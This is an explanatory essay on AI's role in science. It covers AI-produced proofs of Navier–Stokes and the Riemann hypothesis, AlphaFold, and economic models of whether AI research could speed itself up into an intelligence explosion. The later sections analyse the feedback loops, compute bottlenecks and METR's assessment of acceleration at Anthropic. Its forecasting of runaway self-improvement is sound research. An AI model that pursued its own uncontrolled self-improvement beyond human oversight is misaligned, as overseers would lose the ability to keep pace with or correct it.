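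Anyone can run the Lean files, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed review. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that by December researchers still had less confidence in this proof than in a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

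The institute's official wording allows an outside force in one version of the problem, which is the version OpenAI says it solved. OpenAI nevertheless does not intend to claim the prize, a sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, that the company doubts whether a flow with an outside force meets the terms. A breakdown without any force would be more informative. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved one in a 79-page paper on 20 November. They had not then released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

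The two men had also been working on these problems before OpenAI started on them, and they accuse the company of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that it or its agents saw their work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It admits that it started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Problems. Such a rumour is useful even without mathematical details, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computation.

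### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, although OpenAI may have left out correct answers it considered minor.

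A typical result used as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, not counting failed attempts. If every attempt used that much, OpenAI would have used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each published family. Even so, the computation per family would be tiny compared with that used for Navier–Stokes.

People have checked only part of this work. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*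 (2026). A panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the results.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is less than 0.5%, but that counts only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

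### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known manuscript in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even integers, every s for which ζ(s) is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,627.

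OpenAI's manuscript claimed that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring smaller factors, this would limit the error in estimating the number of primes below x to about x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, so the Riemann hypothesis gives a limit a billion times smaller.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had produced with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The next day the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that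 no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

Two other tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier, so the AI had not accidentally proved an easier version, as happened with Erdős problem 124. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct.

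The hypothesis is therefore almost certainly true, but the Clay Institute awards its prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided what to do.

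Alpöge says he guided Claude over about six weeks, choosing the general approach and steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas that Alpöge says he has not mastered. Progress had been fast in the months before. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a lesser result while trying. In October the mathematician Terence Tao thought a proof was unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

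These proofs also bear on Lerchner's suspicion that AI can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's October proof used many things people had toyed with but never put together, which fits Lerchner's view. Keating's first impression of the November proof is that it is completely different. A first impression of a 17-million-line proof is weak evidence, but if mathematicians find a new concept in it, the view that AI only recombines old ones will be much harder to defend.

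### Programs and AI research papers

Programmers can run tests in seconds, but no test covers everything that makes a program good. An automatic test can confirm that an online shop adds up an order correctly. It's much harder to test whether another programmer will be able to change the code safely in three years.

AI research has more of these problems, even though Patel compares it with mathematics. A researcher has to judge whether an experiment was fair, whether the result will hold elsewhere and whether it matters.

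In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

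Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question, though they also know the question best. Newer models might do better, but the failure was in a part of the work that is harder for computers to check. An agent can complete every experiment and still choose the wrong ones or draw a conclusion that the data do not support.

### What AlphaFold solved

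A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment could take months or years. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Predicting the shapes of proteins is one of the most game-like problems in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had determined over decades. Its predictions could also be tested in a fair contest, where teams predicted shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

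Drug developers still had most of their work to do, because a protein's shape is not enough to tell them whether blocking the protein will cure a disease. A developer also has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, reaches the right part of the body and does little harm elsewhere. Then the molecule has to work in people, and roughly nine out of ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved.

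Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, including one year to find the shape of the protein it targets. Predicting the shape instantly would cut the total to 11 years. AlphaFold may save more time by letting developers try proteins they would otherwise have ignored, but patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Even if the enzymes work as Anthropic says, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology independently. If the group's account is accurate, Claude was more like an assistant who joined the project near the end.

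### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Knowledge is also less useful to someone who cannot carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together represent a standard procedure in virus research.

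| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core procedure | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The completion rates correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could detect only a very large difference. The result for growing cells looks better for AI, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success modestly or increased it considerably.

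The models were out of date by late 2026, and the trial tested beginners, not AI systems that control laboratory robots. It still shows why a high score on a biology exam is a poor guide to laboratory results. For example, a beginner may not notice that a cell culture looks unhealthy, so they may never ask the AI what to do.

### How much faster science could go

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six years of thinking and four years of experiments. If an AI does all the thinking in no time, the experiments still take four years, so the project finishes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking becomes k times faster and experiments take a share e of the original time, the speed-up is

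1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

If experiments take 40% of a project's time and AI makes the rest of the work 10 times faster, the whole project becomes about 2.2 times faster. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. Someone who expects AI to transform science therefore has to explain how it would shorten the experiments too, and there are several ways it might.

A better scientist needs fewer experiments. Many experiments are wasted because the idea was wrong, the measurement was too crude or someone had already found the answer, and a careful AI might avoid many of these. Simulation can replace other experiments, as AlphaFold's predictions did for many of those used to find protein shapes. But developers need good data or well-understood physics to build a simulation, and nobody can yet simulate a whole human body well enough to replace a drug trial.

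Laboratories can also work in parallel. Ten laboratories can test ten materials at once, but they cannot find out in one year whether a hip implant will last for ten. Applied to the ten-year project, these replies make a large difference:

| Change | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes no time | 4 years | 2.5 |
| It also takes half as many experiments | 2 years | 5 |
| Ten laboratories also share half of the remaining work | 1.1 years | 9 |

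The last row assumes that the other half of the remaining experiments must run one after another. The bottleneck argument is therefore good evidence against an instant scientific revolution but weak evidence against a ninefold speed-up. Someone would also have to provide the labs, equipment and trained staff.

Delays are hardest to shorten in social science. An economist studying how a guaranteed income affects careers has to pay people for years, and cannot repeat the same decade for a whole country. People also change their behaviour when they learn what researchers predict. An AI could analyse existing records much more thoroughly, but some of the data it needs will not exist until the events have happened.

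### Harder ideas and returns to intelligence

More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress either. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the number of researchers with the progress in chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. In nearly every case, it took more and more research to keep progress at the same pace. For the whole economy, they calculated that research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain steady growth in income per person.

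A thousandfold increase in research effort is about ten doublings, enough to offset 130 years of rising difficulty if the effort needed to sustain progress doubles every 13 years. But if difficulty depends on how much people have already discovered, progress at ten times the historical speed would bring those 130 years of added difficulty in only 13. After that, the AI workforce would have to keep growing to maintain the pace. Bloom and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to doubt that one large increase in AI labour would keep science moving that fast indefinitely, though it doesn't rule out a dramatic period of discovery.

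Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the same limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed the economic idea that an extra farm worker adds little to the harvest if the farm has no spare land. He wrote that people should likewise ask what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each task, and what else the task needs. The limits he listed were slow physical processes, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

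Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took about 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes, so the delay was partly due to the lack of an idea. He also argued that drug trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. A drug with a large effect can pass more quickly.

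Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. To match that tenfold speed-up, a ten-year project that includes four years of experiments would have to finish in one year, so the experiments would have to take at least three-quarters less time. This seems possible where AI can find better measurements or much better drugs, but less likely for ageing, where researchers may need to follow people for decades. Amodei's company sells AI, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but even his forecast is far more limited than what people usually mean by an AI god.

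### Solved problems and scientific impact

AI has clearly solved important problems that people gave it. Open-ended impact requires more than that, because a scientist also has to decide which questions matter and find things that change other people's work. A discovery by AI would be good evidence of such impact if it met these conditions:

- The AI found the question or an important part of the method itself.
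- People with no stake in the company confirmed the result.
- Other researchers used it to do something they could not do before.
- People would not have made the discovery at about the same time anyway.

The Riemann proof easily meets the second condition and probably the fourth. It does less well on the first, since Riemann supplied the question and Alpöge the general approach. The third is harder to judge. Many theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, but mathematicians had already been using them for years. They also hoped that a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true, and nobody has extracted such an explanation yet. Tao compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable and leaves the landscape barren.

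OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has the same weakness. Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture may have done better, since OpenAI says it has already led to further work by others. AlphaFold meets the third condition better than any of these, because biologists worldwide use its predictions, but people had posed the problem decades earlier.

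There is some evidence on the first condition too. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself chose some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, which they consider too specialised or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae. Even if the mathematicians are right, those questions are valuable only if their answers turn out to matter.

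Human understanding may become a less useful test if AI systems start building on one another's results. A later model could use a technique from an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to solve ten more problems before any person had learned it. Patients would benefit from a cure for Alzheimer's disease that worked in independent trials, even if no biologist could explain how an AI had found it.

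## Whether AI research done by AI would speed itself up without limit

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a better way of training AI can improve the next AI system, which may then find a better way still. Researchers disagree about whether this loop would keep getting faster. Each improvement makes AI better at research but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress accelerates only if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty of finding the next improvement.

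### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops, which differ mainly in how long they take:

- Software: AI improves training methods, data and the programs built around a model. The main delay is the three months or so that it takes to train a new leading model.
- Chip technology: AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and print enough chips.
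- Chip production: AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. A new factory takes years.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can use records of their own researchers' work as training data. Chip engineers work at other companies and often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, and robots have improved slowly. Its rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work are:

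| Loops at work | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

Adding the slower loops raises the odds because diminishing returns are weaker in manufacturing than in research. If 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, along with the mines and factories they need, then 2,000 robots can build 2,000 more the next year. Output grows exponentially even if nobody invents anything. Any improvement to the robots shortens the doubling time, though scarce minerals could lengthen it.

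The percentages are judgements and leave out laws, wars and other human obstacles, but they show why evidence against a software explosion is not evidence against a slower one that includes chips. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve more countries, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have important parts of the chip industry. Most research has focused on the software loop, the fastest of the three.

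### The returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do four times as much AI work. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

In general, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency. Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed number of chips:

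1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest go as follows:

| r | Next three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
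|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

When r is 2, each wait is about 71% as long as the last. Infinitely many waits would then add up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, when efficiency would in theory become infinite. When r is 1, the pace never changes, and when r is 0.5, each wait is twice as long as the last. The times in the table all depend on how long the first doubling takes. If a huge AI workforce finished the first doubling in one month, ten doublings would take just over three months with an r of 2, but 85 years with an r of 0.5.

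Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5, and that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take less than two months with an r of 3.6 and 64 years with an r of 0.4.

It is hard to estimate r partly because nobody has a good measure of research effort. Epoch AI tried counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique for training deep networks that came largely from computer vision. Epoch AI also tried counting staff and computation at AI companies, which leaves out universities. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research Epoch AI counted, the true r is higher than its estimates.

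When growth is steady, r can be estimated more simply, as roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But it also cites estimates of efficiency growth from 2.5-fold a year, for the text-prediction stage of training large models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. If effort still tripled each year, r would be 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Whether the loop looks explosive can therefore depend on which improvements a researcher counts as software.

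### The compute bottleneck

The calculation with r also assumes that researchers are all a company needs. In practice they have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Economists often describe two inputs that partly depend on each other with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computation available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1. The weight α sets how much computation matters relative to labour, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one input caps the progress that adding more of the other can produce.

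Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2. If computation stays at 1, K^ρ also stays at 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. The pace of progress rises towards 0.5^(−5), or 32, so a company could not go more than 32 times as fast as before, however many superintelligent researchers it added.

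The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, although at first its exact value hardly matters:

| Research labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Any amount | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is also sensitive to the equal weights, which get less attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If computation therefore has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to about 8.

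Progress at 32 times today's pace would be extraordinary, but it would not last. Near the ceiling, adding AI researchers no longer speeds up research, while ideas keep getting harder to find. With an r of 1, each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, a software explosion must eventually slow down, even if r is well above 1.

### Evidence from four laboratories

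Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer from companies' choices how easily researchers can replace computation. They collected data on wages, staff, chip rental prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, one per company per year. When computation gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that starts using much more of it per researcher can probably substitute one for the other easily, while a company that barely changes the mix probably needs both.

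They expressed the answer as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1. When they counted raw computation, σ was about 2.6, so researchers could easily replace chips. When they counted experiments close to the size of the company's biggest models, σ was about zero, so researchers could not replace experiments at all.

Both answers describe the same ten years, in which a unit of computation became much cheaper and companies bought far more of it for each researcher. That looks like companies substituting computation for researchers. But the models they were training grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies kept paying for these experiments when they could have hired more people to get by with fewer, which suggests that the experiments were necessary. Which answer is right therefore depends on whether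 researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

The data are too thin to settle this. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. A constant ratio also means that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changes in the data, so the assumption partly produces the finding that companies would not cut back on them. The other result depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the threshold of 1, with a margin of error that includes 1.

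### Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument

Sceptics have often borrowed ρ from studies of ordinary industry. One estimate for American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling below 6. Forethought thinks that AI research is much less constrained than a factory, for several reasons:

- Studies of this kind often compare cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment differs only about twofold. Applying them to an intelligence explosion means extending the curve to a ratio thousands or millions of times higher.
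- Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times.
- Better software makes experiments cheaper. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K is not really fixed.
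- AI can improve in many ways, including better use of finished models and better practice data. A company needs only one of them to work without large experiments.

The point about experiments needing less computation matters most, because it counts against the assumption behind the ceiling. A sceptic can answer that low-computation experiments on models the size of older ones teach researchers little about new ones. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster over the past ten years than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-full-size experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that such experiments do not by themselves set the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion, because total computation rose enormously over those ten years and would not rise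 at all in such an explosion.

Some evidence also supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that algorithms have recently improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new ideas help mainly larger models, a company that stopped adding chips would soon get little from its AI researchers' discoveries. But researchers may have found such ideas because they were building ever larger models and had no reason to look for other kinds. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might look for those other kinds and find them.

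Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. That range rests partly on its view that a ceiling below 30 is implausible, which it formed by talking to AI researchers and listing what unlimited talent could do with today's chips. It admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. People at either end of that range would find the formula useful, but they couldn't derive their probability from it.

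Epoch AI has called for experiments because it thinks more analysis of the existing data is unlikely to help much. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of computation and compare what they achieve. It could also test whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones, and measure how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Only companies with enough chips to train a leading model could run the full-scale tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as giving the different amounts of computation to teams of AI agents. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation or both. Their guesses might be poor, but they would at least be about AI research rather than factories.

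### How long each cycle takes

The series with an r of 2 also leaves too little time to train and test a new leading model. By the thirtieth doubling, the wait would be down to about 23 minutes.

Ord shows how much this matters. When AI improves in separate steps, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The times taken by all the steps, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
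- The gains add up without limit.

Both conditions must be met, so steps of a fixed length rule out infinite growth no matter how large the gains are. But if the steps get short fast enough, even small gains will produce infinite growth.

The practical difference is smaller than this sounds. If the series with an r of 2 started at the same pace, but the AI researchers improved only when a new model arrived every three months, efficiency would be about 73 times its starting level after 42 months, when the smooth version has already reached infinity. After 48 months it would be about 780 times. Growth would always stay finite, but a government would still find it hard to keep up.

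Ord considers a different course plausible, in which AI would first shorten the cycle from human speed towards machine speed, accelerating progress. Once the cycle could get no shorter, progress would continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate until it reached some limit and levelled off. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly once a day. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the curve kept its present shape, because each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

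He argues that nobody can tell from a few years of accelerating progress whether an explosion will continue, since that depends on all the later cycles. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report how long their cycles take. These reports would be more informative than another benchmark score, because the most extreme forecasts hold only if the cycles get shorter.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the question with a reproduction number, similar to the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will grow:

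R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. (This σ differs from Whitfill and Wu's.) For example, suppose a gain could raise later productivity by 3% but makes further progress 2% harder. If half of the benefit survives, R is 0.75 and the effect shrinks with each cycle. If the company gets better at checking and adopting its AI's ideas, so that 80% survives, R is 1.2 and the effect grows.

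In the simplest version of this model, extra chips and staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI is driving it, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look the same as ordinary progress. R can also fall back below 1 as ideas get harder to find, which would end the acceleration until someone opened a new line of research.

Burtsev adds that companies can cross the threshold together when none would alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's, their combined R is 1.1. The whole industry would then accelerate without any single company pulling far ahead, much as Hanson expected. The acceleration would stop if the companies became secretive enough. The model does not include estimates of these quantities today, and Burtsev presents his simulations as demonstrations, not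 forecasts.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A tenfold increase in effective compute has corresponded to a gain of about 15 points on this index, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5.

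When r is 1, progress accelerates only if doubling the efficiency of AI software more than doubles research effort. That doubling of efficiency corresponds to 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The real figure seems to be lower. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. About 16 points later, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about half, but the next doubling requires twice as much effort, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop cannot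 yet sustain acceleration by itself.

How firm that conclusion is depends on the growth of software efficiency, which they assumed to be threefold a year:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, 9% would already be enough. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers tasks that people do, whereas research needs computation as well. In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Those gains correspond to only 2% to 4% a point, below every threshold in the table.

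Ramez Naam, who wrote a guest post on Smith's blog, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. By comparison, 15% is less than twice 9%. Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from how much one trusts the engineers. If AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' method would give a shortfall about as large as Naam's.

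An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. AI might have made engineers 1.3 times as productive by the eighth point and 4 times as productive by the sixteenth. The overall average would still be 9% a point, but the average over the last eight would be 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is a reason to doubt that one had begun by September 2026, when they wrote, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028.

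Their calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which can be used to buy more chips. A loop too weak to accelerate on fixed hardware might therefore still accelerate in a growing business. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this, but they would need five more quantities to use it, including how much economic output rises when AI improves. A loop that depends on selling AI and building data centres would also be slower than one that runs through software.

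### Scarce data and lopsided progress

All these models assume that better software can make AI more capable. But an AI also has to learn from data, and more thinking cannot always produce that data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering poor text out of a training set, for example, may give a large improvement, but a company can get most of that benefit only once. Other researchers have found that most algorithmic progress lets an AI learn more from the same data. If they are right, a shortage of data becomes less of a problem as algorithms improve.

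The shortage would probably affect AI research less than other work. An AI company can record every experiment it runs, and its AI can write practice problems in programming and mathematics with answers that a computer can check. But the AI cannot write a reliable account of how 10,000 patients will respond to a new drug. Ord also points out that people never put a lot of useful knowledge into words. For example, an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how.

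AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI software while its other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow skills than in all skills at once. The acceleration would probably appear first in work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and games. Progress might be uneven even within AI research. If AI could improve only some of the processes in a training run, progress would speed up briefly and then stall until AI, or a person, found a way to improve the others.

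The lopsidedness might not last. An AI trying only to raise its scores on a few benchmarks could discover how to learn from as few examples as people need, or how to keep learning after its training ends. Its successors could then pick up much of the nurse's knowledge on the ward, and a shortage of written data would no longer hold them back.

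## What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about acceleration

AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic let a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine some of it. For eleven weeks the team studied unreleased models' scores, data on training compute and staffing, and records of how employees used AI. It also interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

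METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result.

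The main public measure of acceleration comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

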